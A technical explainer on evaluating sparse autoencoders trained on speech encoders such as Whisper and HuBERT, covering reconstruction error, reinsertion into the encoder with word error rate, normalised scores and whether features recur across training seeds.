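# Evaluating sparse autoencoders on speech encoders beyond reconstruction error

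## Speech encoders, sparse autoencoders and the numbers usually reported

A speech encoder is a neural network that turns a recording into a sequence of vectors, usually fifty per second, that other programs can use to identify the words, the speaker or the mood. The vectors are hard to interpret because each of their several hundred numbers tends to respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that rewrites each vector as a longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero. Researchers hope that each entry in the list, called a "feature", stands for something a person could name, such as a vowel, a laugh or a hum in the background. SAEs were first built for language models, and most of the work on speech dates from 2025 and 2026.

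SAE papers nearly always report the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between the original vector and the copy the SAE builds from its features. Training directly reduces this error, so a low value mostly confirms that training worked. Other tests are needed to determine whether the features mean anything and whether the encoder relies on them.

### Whisper, HuBERT and WavLM

Whisper is OpenAI's speech recogniser. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained it on 680,000 hours of internet audio with transcripts, 117,000 of them in 96 languages other than English. Its input is a spectrogram, computed from the sound wave, which records the energy in each of 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. *DiCoW* (2025), which adapts Whisper to pick out one speaker among several, reports that a 30-second input makes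 3,000 spectrogram columns, that two convolutional layers halve that number, and that shorter clips are padded with zeros to full length. The encoder therefore always works on 1,500 frames of 20 milliseconds. A five-second clip fills only 250 of them and the other 1,250 are padding, so anyone who averages over frames has to decide whether to include the padding.

A stack of Transformer layers then updates each frame's vector, and in every layer the update can depend on all the other frames in the clip. Whisper-small has 12 of these layers and vectors of 768 numbers; the large model has 32 layers and vectors of 1,280 numbers. The other half of Whisper, the decoder, turns the encoder's final vectors into text piece by piece. Radford and colleagues also trained Whisper on audio without speech, for which the correct output is a special "no speech" marker.

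Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) trained HuBERT without transcripts on 960 hours of English audiobooks. They first sorted short slices of the sound into 100 clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. They then hid spans of ten frames from the network and trained it to predict each hidden frame's cluster from the surrounding audio. For a second round of training, they grouped the network's own sixth-layer vectors into 500 new clusters. HuBERT takes the raw waveform, sampled 16,000 times a second, and outputs one vector per 20 milliseconds. The base version has 12 layers and 768-dimensional vectors, the same as Whisper-small's encoder, which makes the two convenient to compare.

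WavLM is trained like HuBERT, but on noisier input. In *WavLM*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) mixed background noise or a second voice into part of the utterance and trained the network to predict the cluster labels of the original speech, so it had to keep track of the main speaker. They also enlarged the training set to 94,000 hours by adding podcasts, YouTube and European Parliament recordings to the audiobooks. WavLM Base again has 12 layers of 768 numbers, and WavLM Large has 24 layers of 1,024.

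HuBERT and WavLM output vectors, not text. Radford and colleagues regard the lack of an equally good decoder as a crucial weakness of such encoders, because someone has to train an extra part before the model can perform a task. Hsu and colleagues added a new output layer to HuBERT and trained it on labelled speech to produce text. A common method for WavLM, used in *Dissecting the Segmentation Model of End-to-End Diarization with Vector Clustering* (2025), is to learn a weighted sum of all the layers and pass it to a separate task model. An evaluator can therefore change something inside Whisper's encoder and look at the transcript, whereas every score for HuBERT or WavLM depends on both the encoder and the added part.

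The simplest added part is a probe, which is a small classifier (often logistic regression) trained on frozen vectors to predict a label such as the speaker's gender or the current vowel. A high probe score shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the encoder uses it.

The word error rate (WER) of a transcript is the number of words the system substituted, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words in the correct text. Because insertions count, WER has no upper limit. If the correct text is "yes" and the system writes "thank you for watching", there are one substitution and three insertions against one word, so the WER is 400%. WER also counts harmless differences in spelling and format as errors. Radford and colleagues found that standardising the text first lowered WER by up to 50 percent on several datasets, usually because of a quirk such as contractions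 split by a space, so two WER figures are comparable only if the text was standardised by the same rules. The character error rate (CER) is the same calculation on characters, and it suits languages that do not put spaces between words. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) uses WER for English and CER for Chinese.

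### Superposition and the SAE equations

The superposition hypothesis is the main reason for training an SAE. A 768-dimensional space has at most 768 directions at right angles to one another. If only a few properties are present at any moment, though, a network can store many more than 768 properties by giving each its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly, though this overlap causes some interference. Each coordinate then takes part in representing many properties, which would explain why single coordinates are so hard to interpret. An SAE tries to recover these directions and identify the few that are active in each frame.

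In symbols, let $x$ be the encoder's vector for one frame, with $d$ numbers, and let $z$ be the SAE's vector, with $m$ numbers, where $m$ is much larger than $d$. The SAE encodes and decodes as follows:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so the copy $\hat{x}$ is a constant plus a few directions, each multiplied by the activation of its feature. In the older designs training minimises

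$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and $\Omega$ penalises activity, typically by adding up the sizes of the activations. The constant $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between a faithful copy and a sparse one.

The size $m$ is the dictionary width, and L0 is the number of non-zero entries in $z$. A reconstruction error is hard to interpret without both, because an SAE with more active features can reconstruct its input more easily.

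Later designs drop the penalty and enforce sparsity directly. *LangFIR* (2026), a paper on steering the output language of text models, briefly describes the two main ones. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU keeps any entry above a learned threshold.

A toy frame with four numbers and an SAE with eight features shows the TopK version at work, with $k = 2$:

- The encoder's vector is $x = (0.9,\ 0.1,\ -0.4,\ 0.2)$.
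- Multiplying by $W_{\text{enc}}$ and adding the bias gives eight scores, say $(0.1,\ 0.8,\ -0.3,\ 0.05,\ 0,\ 0.5,\ 0.2,\ -0.6)$.
- TopK keeps 0.8 for feature 2 and 0.5 for feature 6, so L0 is 2.
- If feature 2 has the direction $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, feature 6 has $(0, 0, -0.8, 0.6)$ and the decoder's bias is zero, the copy is $\hat{x} = (0.8,\ 0,\ -0.4,\ 0.3)$.
- The copy is off by 0.1 in three places, which makes a squared error of 0.03, about 3% of the squared length of $x$.

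TopK keeps the same number of entries for every frame, including silent ones. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), by Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda, applies the limit to the whole batch instead, so the SAE keeps the $Bk$ largest entries across all $B$ frames. Suppose the toy frame shares a batch with a silent one whose only positive scores are 0.15 and 0.05. TopK would keep two entries from each frame, whereas BatchTopK keeps the four largest of the sixteen: 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 from the first frame and 0.15 from the silent one.

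At inference, that rule would make a frame's features depend on the rest of the batch, so a BatchTopK SAE switches to a single global threshold, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains. L0 is then an average. The hallucination study by Aparin and colleagues describes its SAEs as having "exactly 50" active features per frame, but the AudioSAE code repository's documentation for the same checkpoints gives roughly 50, varying by clip and layer. Evaluators who count how often features fire should state which rule they used, since a weak activation can count under one and be set to zero under the other.

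Some features never fire. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), by Leo Gao and colleagues, flags a feature as dead during training if it has not fired for a set number of tokens, typically 10 million. At fifty frames a second, that would be about 56 hours of audio. To revive dead features, the paper adds an auxiliary loss that trains them to predict what the live features failed to reconstruct. The label depends heavily on the data, because a feature for sneezing will look dead on a few hours of audiobooks. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark on synthetic data, found that many of the features labelled dead in its BatchTopK SAEs did fire, but far too rarely for the counting window to catch.

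Most reports consist of the reconstruction error, L0, the number of dead features, and often the fraction of variance explained. This fraction is one minus the ratio of the total squared error to the total squared distance of the vectors from their mean.

### The AudioSAE models

Many of the results in later sections come from the SAEs in *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026, EACL). *AudioSAE* trained a separate SAE on every encoder layer of several models and focused its analysis on HuBERT-base and Whisper-small. For these two models, each SAE expands 768 dimensions to 6,144 features and has $k = 50$, so about 0.8% of the features are active in an average frame.

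They chose these settings with a sweep. BatchTopK did slightly better than TopK and JumpReLU on reconstruction and sparsity. They tried values of $k$ from 25 to 200 and dictionaries 8 and 32 times as wide as the encoder's vectors. The wider dictionaries reconstructed about as well as the narrower ones and had more live features in total, but a larger share of their features stayed dead. The share of live features correlated only weakly with reconstruction quality, so neither measure can replace the other. They also tried EnCodec, an audio compression network. The SAE trained on it had about as many live features as the encoder had dimensions, and they dropped EnCodec because the code was not sparse enough to be useful.

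Training ran for 200,000 steps on batches of 2,500 vectors, each scaled to unit length. That is 500 million frames, or just under 2,800 hours of audio. A shuffled buffer supplied the frames in random order, and there was no auxiliary loss to revive dead features. On average, speech made up about 40% of a batch, music 45% and other sounds 15%. The team gave extra weight to several collections of noise and sound events, and occasionally mixed noise or music into the recordings.

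The paper describes HuBERT as trained on 60,000 hours of speech, but that figure belongs to the larger versions. The base checkpoint used in the analysis was trained on 960 hours of audiobooks. More than half of its SAE's training vectors therefore came from kinds of sound that were almost absent from the encoder's own training data, whereas Whisper was trained on far more varied internet audio. This may explain some of the differences between the two sets of features.

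The public release covers five encoders and does not include WavLM:

| Encoder | Layers, one SAE each | Vector width | Features per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT-base | 12 | 768 | 6,144 |
| HuBERT-large | 24 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Whisper-small | 12 | 768 | 6,144 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 32 | 1,280 | 10,240 |
| Whisper-large-v3-turbo | 32 | 1,280 | 10,240 |

The repository contains code for running the SAEs and inspecting their features, but not for training, probing or steering. This makes it easier for an outsider to check what a feature responds to than to repeat the paper's other experiments.

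### What is different about speech

SAE methods come from text models, where each vector belongs to a token, which is a word or part of one. Speech has no such units. Hsu and colleagues list the difficulties this caused in training HuBERT: an utterance contains many sounds, no dictionary of sounds exists beforehand, and the boundaries between sounds are not marked. The same difficulties affect evaluation. For example, a 100-millisecond vowel covers five frames, whose vectors are nearly identical.

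The SAE does not account for the similarity between adjacent frames. *Priors in Time* (2025) finds that TopK and BatchTopK both assume the codes of different samples are independent draws. Training does not reward a feature for staying active throughout a vowel. In an evaluation, frames from the same vowel are not independent evidence, and a random split of frames would put near-duplicates in both the training and test sets. Splitting by clip, and preferably by speaker, avoids that.

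Many labels, such as accent or emotion, apply to a whole clip, so evaluators also have to reduce hundreds of frames to one value per feature. In AudioSAE, Aparin and colleagues take the maximum over the clip. In their hallucination study, they average over the frames in which the feature is active. Under either rule, a feature that fires strongly in a single frame can look as important as one that fires throughout.

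Each frame's vector can contain information from both earlier and later audio, so a feature may fire at the end of a word because of how the word began. Even a feature that lines up with a sound on the spectrogram may also be responding to the audio around it.

Each frame also holds several kinds of information. *WavLM* lists speaker identity, manner of speaking and spoken content among what a speech signal carries, and the room and the microphone also affect the signal. *A Comprehensive Study of Content Representations for Speech Synthesis* (2026) places raw HuBERT and WavLM features among those that nearly preserve the original audio, including the speaker's identity. In *Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces*, Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026) split WavLM's vectors into a content part and a speaker part. Pitch was strongly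 tied to the leading dimension of the speaker part and also appeared in a later dimension of the content part.

An SAE could learn a feature for one vowel, or a feature for that vowel in a low voice over a telephone line, and either could help it reconstruct the frame. Training for sparsity does not make the SAE more likely to separate these properties as a phonetician would. *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders* (Guta, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds labels and extra training objectives to separate content from speaker.

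### What a low error leaves open

Quite different dictionaries can have the same error. In the toy example, a single feature pointing along $(0.8,\ 0,\ -0.4,\ 0.3)$ would give the same copy as the two features, with an L0 of 1. An evaluator could not tell from the error which of the two dictionaries is closer to how the encoder works.

Squared error also depends only on the size of a deviation, regardless of how it affects the rest of the model. A small error in a direction that Whisper's decoder depends on could ruin the transcript, while a larger one elsewhere might do no harm. A natural first test is to put the reconstruction back into the encoder and check whether the output stays about the same. Even if it does, the features might be an accident of one training run, so the next step is to check whether they reappear in another run and whether they have counterparts in other layers or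 encoders.

It is worth asking what a feature means, and how to score the answer, only after that. A feature with a convincing label may still predict accent or emotion no better than the raw activations, so the two need to be compared directly, using a handful of features at a time. Even when a property is found in a few features, removing them may not remove the property, and may damage other information. The same concern applies to steering Whisper, where changing some features may stop it from inventing speech in a noisy recording but may also damage its transcripts of real speech. Any of these results, if it comes from English audiobooks, might not hold for Mandarin or for speech in a crowded room.

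## Putting the reconstruction back into the encoder

In the reinsertion test, the evaluator replaces one layer's vectors with the SAE's reconstructions, leaves the rest of the model unchanged, and checks whether the model can still perform its task. If it can't, the SAE has lost information the task requires, and there is little point in interpreting its features as an account of how the model works.

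### Running the test on Whisper

The procedure is short:

1. Transcribe a test set with the intact model and compute the WER.
2. Run the encoder up to the chosen layer, pass each frame's vector through the SAE, and put the output in the vector's place.
3. Let the remaining encoder layers and the decoder run as usual, and compute the WER again.
4. Repeat for every other layer, one at a time.

Both runs need the same text standardisation and the same decoding settings. In their hallucination study, Aparin and colleagues had Whisper always pick the most likely next token. With no randomness in the decoder, any change in the transcript comes from reinserting the reconstruction.

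AudioSAE trained its models on vectors scaled to unit length, so the evaluator has to rescale each reconstruction to the original vector's length. Otherwise the next layer receives vectors of the wrong length, and the test fails for reasons unrelated to the features.

Padding can also distort the result. For AudioSAE's stability experiments, Aparin and colleagues kept the $50n$ largest activations across a clip of $n$ frames. A five-second clip padded to 1,500 frames therefore keeps 75,000 activations. If few of these fall on the padding, the 250 frames of speech get more than 50 each on average, and the SAE may reconstruct them more accurately than it would in a full 30 seconds of speech. A fixed activation threshold avoids this.

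WER measures only the accuracy of the words, so an SAE could discard all information about the speaker's voice without changing it. Reinsertion can also correct some words and introduce errors in others, and these changes offset each other in the WER. To detect them, the evaluator can score the new transcript against the unmodified model's transcript as well as the correct text.

### HuBERT and WavLM need a fixed classifier

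For HuBERT and WavLM, the test uses an added classifier or small recogniser, which must be trained on the intact vectors and then frozen before it receives the reconstructions. Suppose an SAE flipped the sign of every number in every vector. A new classifier trained on the flipped vectors would do as well as one trained and tested on the originals, but the frozen classifier would fail, as would any later layer trained on the original vectors.

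In AudioSAE, Aparin and colleagues trained new logistic regressions on the reconstructed vectors to classify speaker gender, clean versus noisy speech, five accents and five emotions. The full SAE did not lower performance and may have raised it for emotion. A simple classifier can therefore learn to extract this information from the reconstructions, but the experiment doesn't show whether a component built for the original vectors still could.

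Task models that use a learned weighted sum of all layers make the test harder to interpret. If the evaluator replaces layer 8, the task model still receives the original outputs of the layers below it and may perform well using those. A classifier that reads a single layer, either the replaced one or a later one, gives a clearer result. It also helps to train several classifiers, for words, speaker and emotion at least, because each one's accuracy falls only when the reconstruction loses information that its own task needs.

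Measuring how far the vectors have moved is no substitute for putting the reconstruction back into the encoder, because a deviation that looks negligible in one encoder could be large by the standards of another. *Quieter Than the Room* (2026) measured how far disturbances to the audio shift the clip-averaged vectors of eight frozen encoders, using cosine distance, which compares directions. At the last layer, the distances for wav2vec 2.0 Large Robust were about a thousand times smaller than for the others.

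### A score between the intact and the wiped layer

A rise in WER from 2% to 4% is hard to compare with a fall in accuracy from 96% to 92%. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs on language models, use a score called "loss recovered", which puts reinsertion on a scale with two fixed points. The same formula works with a speech model's error rate:

$$S = \frac{E_{\text{wiped}} - E_{\text{SAE}}}{E_{\text{wiped}} - E_{\text{intact}}}$$

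Here $E_{\text{intact}}$ is the error of the untouched model, $E_{\text{SAE}}$ the error with the reconstruction in place, and $E_{\text{wiped}}$ the error with the layer wiped. A score of 1 means that inserting the reconstruction did not increase the error, and 0 means that the error was as high as with the layer wiped.

Karvonen and colleagues ablate a layer by setting its activations to zero. The alternative is to replace every frame's activation with the layer's average, computed beforehand on other recordings. An all-zero vector may do extra damage because it never occurs in normal use, which would make the SAE look better than it is. The average is usually the stricter baseline. It is also consistent with the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for an SAE that always outputs the mean.

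WER is a problem in this formula because it has no upper limit. Wiping a layer puts a constant vector in every frame, so no information about the recording gets past that layer. If the decoder then outputs nothing, every word counts as a deletion and the WER is exactly 100%. If it outputs text that isn't in the recording, the WER could be 300%. For a model whose WER rises from 2.11% to 6.55% under reinsertion, the SAE scores 0.955 when the wiped WER is 100% and 0.985 when it is 300%. The SAE scores higher in the second case because the wiped model output more wrong words. Capping the wiped WER at 100% removes this effect.

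Even then, a score of 0.955 can look like a success although the model makes three times as many errors. A classifier with two equally common classes has a floor of 50%, so a drop in accuracy from 96% to 92% gives 0.913, which is a lower score for a similar loss in percentage points. The score is useful for comparing layers or SAEs on one task, but the raw error rates should always appear beside it.

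### The English results

The published figures come from the two studies by Aparin and colleagues, which used the same family of SAEs. LibriSpeech contains English audiobook recordings, with an easier test set ("clean") and a harder one ("other"). FLEURS contains sentences read aloud in many languages.

| Study and model | Layer replaced | Test set | WER intact (%) | WER with reinsertion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
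| AudioSAE, Whisper-small | Last | LibriSpeech clean | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Hallucination study, Whisper-small | Average over layers | LibriSpeech clean | 3.50 | 3.67 |
| | | LibriSpeech other | 10.28 | 8.94 |
| | | FLEURS English | 9.60 | 8.81 |
| Hallucination study, Whisper-large-v3 | Average over layers | LibriSpeech clean | 2.11 | 6.55 |
| | | LibriSpeech other | 4.02 | 10.06 |
| | | FLEURS English | 5.75 | 11.55 |

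Reinsertion does little harm to Whisper-small on clean audiobooks, but this test favours the SAE because its training data included LibriSpeech. The two studies also report different error rates for the intact model on the same test set, 5.1% and 3.50%. Different decoding settings or text standardisation could explain this gap, which is far larger than the effect of reinsertion in either study. Only differences within one study are therefore meaningful, and without error bars a change of 0.1 or 0.2 points may be noise.

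Whisper-small improved on the two harder test sets. The SAE may have removed something that was misleading the decoder. Or the intact model may have produced long runs of repeated or invented words on a few clips, which can weigh heavily in WER, and reinsertion happened to stop them. Either way, the model's behaviour has changed, and an evaluator who wants a faithful copy should count that as a deviation even though the normalised score is above 1.

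Whisper-large-v3 did much worse than the AudioSAE result alone would suggest, with WER tripling on clean audiobooks and roughly doubling on FLEURS instead of barely changing. Recognition of Chinese speech also got worse under reinsertion in both models, as a later section describes.

### Why one layer cannot stand for the others

The large model's average WER of 6.55% could come from very different results across its 32 layers. Every layer's SAE could be mediocre, with a WER near 6.55%. Or 31 SAEs could be excellent, leaving the WER at 2.11%, while one is useless and pushes it to about 144%.

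For individual layers, the hallucination study reports WER only with steering, in which Aparin and colleagues changed selected features before putting the reconstruction back. The large model's steered WER on clean audiobooks was 2.27% at layer 26 and 2.38% at layer 32. Reconstruction alone therefore probably does little harm at those two layers, so other layers must cause most of the damage. In Whisper-small, the same kind of intervention gave a WER of 4.45% at the last layer and 123.95% at the first. The team had tuned the intervention's strength on the last layer, so the first-layer result is stronger evidence that the layer is fragile than that its SAE reconstructs poorly.

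Such differences are likely because every layer has its own SAE, trained on different vectors. An error at layer 1 also passes through all the remaining layers, which may shrink or magnify it, while an error at the last layer goes straight to the decoder. AudioSAE's figure of 5.2% therefore supports work on the features of Whisper-small's last layer but is very weak evidence about layer 3. Plotting the same measurement for every layer would show whether the layers differ, and it needs no further training.

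### Faithful copies with meaningless features

An SAE can score perfectly on this test even if its features explain nothing. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active feature could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly. In speech, such an SAE would have one feature for every possible frame, and Whisper would transcribe as well as it does without the SAE.

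Less extreme failures occur in practice. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial 100-dimensional vectors, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions, and trained SAEs on them with exactly 3,200 features and an L0 of 20. When some directions were common and others rare, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the true directions, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka found only 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. If speech SAEs behave similarly, they are more likely to miss a feature for sneezing than one for a frequent vowel, and a WER test on audiobooks would not reveal the loss.

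The artificial directions were random, and the dictionary was 32 times as wide as the vectors, compared with 8 times in AudioSAE, so the percentages may not carry over. But on a real language model, Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with some weights frozen at random values, or kept close to them, explained nearly as much variance as fully trained ones (0.79 against 0.85). Such a partly random SAE would make a good control for Whisper. If it also passed the reinsertion test, passing would be weak evidence of what the trained SAE had learned.

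The most direct evidence for audio encoders comes from *Faithful Is Not Interpretable* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, ICML 2026), which audits seven frozen encoders with SAEs, transcoders, steering, feature removal and corrupted audio. A transcoder resembles an SAE but learns to reproduce the output of one part of a network from that part's input (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, 2025). The transcoders in the audio study use a sparse set of features to predict the next layer's vectors from the current layer's.

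Batra and colleagues report in their abstract that transcoders explained up to 99.8% of the variance in the next layer, but that they found no "class-monosemantic routing" in Whisper-S. The abstract does not define the term or say how the team scored monosemanticity, which generally means that a feature responds to only one thing. A natural reading is that no path between layers ran through features devoted to a single labelled class, such as one type of sound. Across the layer transitions, the correlation between variance explained and monosemanticity was 0.123, so a straight-line fit on one measure would account for about 1.5% of the variation in the other.

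Each Transformer layer adds an update to the vector it receives, so neighbouring layers can be very similar, and a transcoder might reach a high score largely by copying its input. Copying the current layer would therefore be a sensible baseline. The correlation would also be low if nearly all the transcoders explained almost everything, because their scores would vary little. The absence of class-specific routes depends on the classes used, since a feature for one consonant would not count if the labels were types of music or emotion. Transcoders are not inherently unreadable, as Paulo and colleagues found their features significantly more interpretable than SAE features in language models. The audit does show that a transcoder can predict the next layer almost perfectly without any of the readable structure the audit team was looking for.

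SAEBench has the broadest comparison, though only for text. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries from coarse to fine, reconstructed less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs for a given number of active features. But at the usual sparsity levels, they scored best on five of the eight measures. One of these tests for absorption, where a general feature such as "mammal" fails to fire on pigs because a "pig" feature fires instead. Another, RAVEL, tests whether changing features can make a model place Paris in Japan while still associating the city with the French language. Similarly, wider dictionaries recovered more of the loss, but absorption got worse in most designs.

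Some of that evidence has since weakened. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated the measurements with different random seeds, tracked the scores during training and checked them on artificial data. Scores on two measures, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, could get worse as an SAE trained, and Chanin advises against using them. Both are among the five measures on which Matryoshka scored best. The other three are RAVEL, whose separation score was very stable across seeds; the absorption test, which Chanin did not audit; and a probing test, which was noisier with a single feature. There is still evidence that reconstruction and usefulness can diverge, but it rests on fewer measures.

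Chanin also found that plain squared error distinguished SAEs more clearly and consistently than any other measure. Squared error is therefore useful for tracking a training run, but the SAE with the lowest error can be the wrong choice. In speech, the routed SAE of Guta and colleagues separates properties better than an ordinary SAE but has a higher reconstruction error.

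## Whether the same features return in another training run, layer or encoder

An SAE starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Two SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds can reconstruct it about equally well using different features. If an evaluator finds a laughter feature in one run but not in the next, the encoder can't be the cause, because it is the same in both. The second SAE may have spread laughter over several features or used its capacity for something else. The missing feature is therefore weak evidence about the encoder, but it shows that a claim such as "HuBERT has a laughter feature" describes only one SAE until someone repeats the training.

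### How much the seed matters in language models

The most detailed evidence comes from text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used different random seeds but the same data in the same order. They then matched the two SAEs' features one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if both methods gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% in a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had good explanations, so a convincing label does not mean that a feature will return in another training run.

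In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared, again with a cosine threshold of 0.7. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing these unstable features barely affected reconstruction or next-word prediction, even when the team removed four times as many to make up for their firing less often.

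Together, the unstable features still spanned nearly the same subspace across runs. Any plane can be described by many different pairs of axes, and each SAE may learn a different pair. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data in which some of the true features lay in a single plane. Features in the plane reappeared about 25% of the time, and the others almost always did. A feature that fails to reappear can therefore belong to a subspace that every SAE represents but divides differently, although the team does not claim that this explains every case.

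Feature stability also depends on $k$. In this study, raising $k$ from 32 to 80 increased the share of unstable features from 5% to 12%, while TopK and BatchTopK were almost equally seed-dependent. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a much steeper effect, with about 64% of features stable at $k = 64$, 56% at 128 and almost none at 256. AudioSAE's $k$ of 50 is near the low end of these values, where features were more stable, but its encoders and dictionary widths are different.

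### Coverage, with a ten-frame example

Instead of comparing directions, Aparin and colleagues compare the times at which features fire. Their measure, coverage, reduces each feature to a 1 in every frame where it is active and a 0 everywhere else. For a feature $a$ in one SAE and a feature $b$ in another, the intersection over union (IoU) is

$$\text{IoU}(a,b) = \frac{\text{frames where both fire}}{\text{frames where at least one fires}}$$

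SAE B covers a feature $a$ of SAE A if any of B's features has an IoU above 0.5 with $a$. Coverage is the number of A's features that B covers.

Suppose feature $a$ fires in frames 3 to 6 of a ten-frame clip, and the other SAE has these four candidates:

| Candidate | Active frames | Both fire | At least one fires | IoU | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b_1$ | 4–7 | 3 | 5 | 0.60 | Yes |
| $b_2$ | 5–8 | 2 | 6 | 0.33 | No |
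| $b_3$ | 3–4 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | No |
| $b_4$ | 5–6 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | No |

If $b_1$ is removed, $a$ is no longer covered, even though $b_3$ and $b_4$ together fire in exactly the right frames. An even split into two features always fails this way because each half reaches only 0.5.

The measure is also sensitive to timing. If one feature always fires for $n$ frames in a row and its partner does the same one frame later, their IoU is $(n-1)/(n+1)$, so the pair passes only if $n$ is at least 4. Many consonants are shorter than four frames. Activation strength has no effect once a feature counts as active.

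Chance matches are rare, since two unrelated features that each fire in 1% of frames would have an IoU of about 0.005. Shared silence is a bigger concern, because features that respond to it could match easily. Aparin and colleagues used 500 clips each from LibriSpeech, the sound-event collection FSD50K and the music collection MTG-Jamendo. The LibriSpeech clips average almost exactly 30 seconds, while the others average about three. Typical LibriSpeech utterances are much shorter than 30 seconds, so padding may account for many of the frames.

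### Two HuBERT seeds and a single Whisper run

AudioSAE compares two HuBERT SAEs with different seeds, and compares finished SAEs with their checkpoints from halfway through training. The table gives the number of covered features, with the share of all 6,144 in brackets.

| Comparison | Test audio | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, two seeds | LibriSpeech | 419 (7%) | 1,768 (29%) | 2,930 (48%) | 4,295 (70%) | 3,164 (51%) |
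| | FSD50K | 447 (7%) | 1,395 (23%) | 2,292 (37%) | 2,725 (44%) | 1,826 (30%) |
| | Music | 363 (6%) | 1,517 (25%) | 2,537 (41%) | 3,390 (55%) | 2,267 (37%) |
| HuBERT, finished and halfway | LibriSpeech | 1,532 (25%) | 2,495 (41%) | 3,637 (59%) | 5,049 (82%) | 4,340 (71%) |
| Whisper-small, finished and halfway | LibriSpeech | 1,277 (21%) | 1,987 (32%) | 1,610 (26%) | 3,746 (61%) | 4,650 (76%) |

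According to the paper's abstract, "over 50%" of features stay consistent across seeds. On LibriSpeech, the share exceeds 50% only at layers 10 and 12, and only just at layer 12. On music, it exceeds 50% only at layer 10, and on FSD50K at none of the five layers. These figures can't be compared directly with the 42% for Pythia, because an IoU of 0.5 and a cosine similarity of 0.7 are different matching criteria.

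The lower coverage on FSD50K may be partly due to the test audio. The FSD50K clips total about 25 minutes, compared with more than four hours for LibriSpeech. Features for speech sounds may never fire on such a sample, in which case they can't count as covered, even if they reliably return. Counting only features that fire a minimum number of times on the test audio would remove this problem.

Features that are dead on all audio cause the same problem. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) filters out collapsed features by requiring a feature's encoder and decoder directions to have a cosine similarity above 0.1. In AudioSAE's hyperparameter sweep, the number of live features was always at least twice the encoder's width, or 1,536 of 6,144. The coverage counts give a better bound. At HuBERT's first layer, 1,672 features matched the halfway checkpoint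 on music, and each must have fired to be counted. The 419 matches between seeds are therefore at most 25% of the live features, which is still low.

Unfinished training could explain some of the remaining disagreement between seeds. At layer 1, only a quarter of the finished SAE's features match any feature the same SAE had halfway through training. If the features were still changing that much late in training, two seeds would be unlikely to agree. Training for more steps might help, but it probably wouldn't fix the problem completely. Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 8% of GPT-2 features remained unstable even after 10 billion training tokens.

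The tables contain no second seed for Whisper. The two Whisper checkpoints share their initial weights and first 100,000 steps, so the 76% at layer 12 should be compared with HuBERT's 71% for the same kind of comparison, not with the 51% for two seeds. In their later hallucination study, Aparin and colleagues used the one released SAE for each Whisper size and reported no retraining, so the features they steered could be specific to one training run.

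The steering effect might still persist after retraining. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve physics equations, found an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35 between matched features from different SAE seeds. However, its results on where causal effects were concentrated still held when the underlying networks were retrained. For Whisper, the most useful check would be to train a new SAE, select its features by the same procedure and test whether steering them has the same effect.

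Comparing two seeds also can't show whether a feature returns in nearly every run or only half the time. With ten more runs, an evaluator could estimate a return rate for each feature. Predicting stability from one run takes less compute, and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* does this with six statistics of the trained SAE. Given one stable and one unstable feature, its classifier ranks the stable one higher about 87% of the time, compared with 61% using firing frequency alone. An evaluator would need to test the classifier on speech SAEs trained with several seeds before using it on Whisper.

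A randomly initialised encoder would be another good control. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although automatic explanations of them could still score highly. The same experiment on an untrained HuBERT would show how much coverage comes from the audio and the architecture alone.

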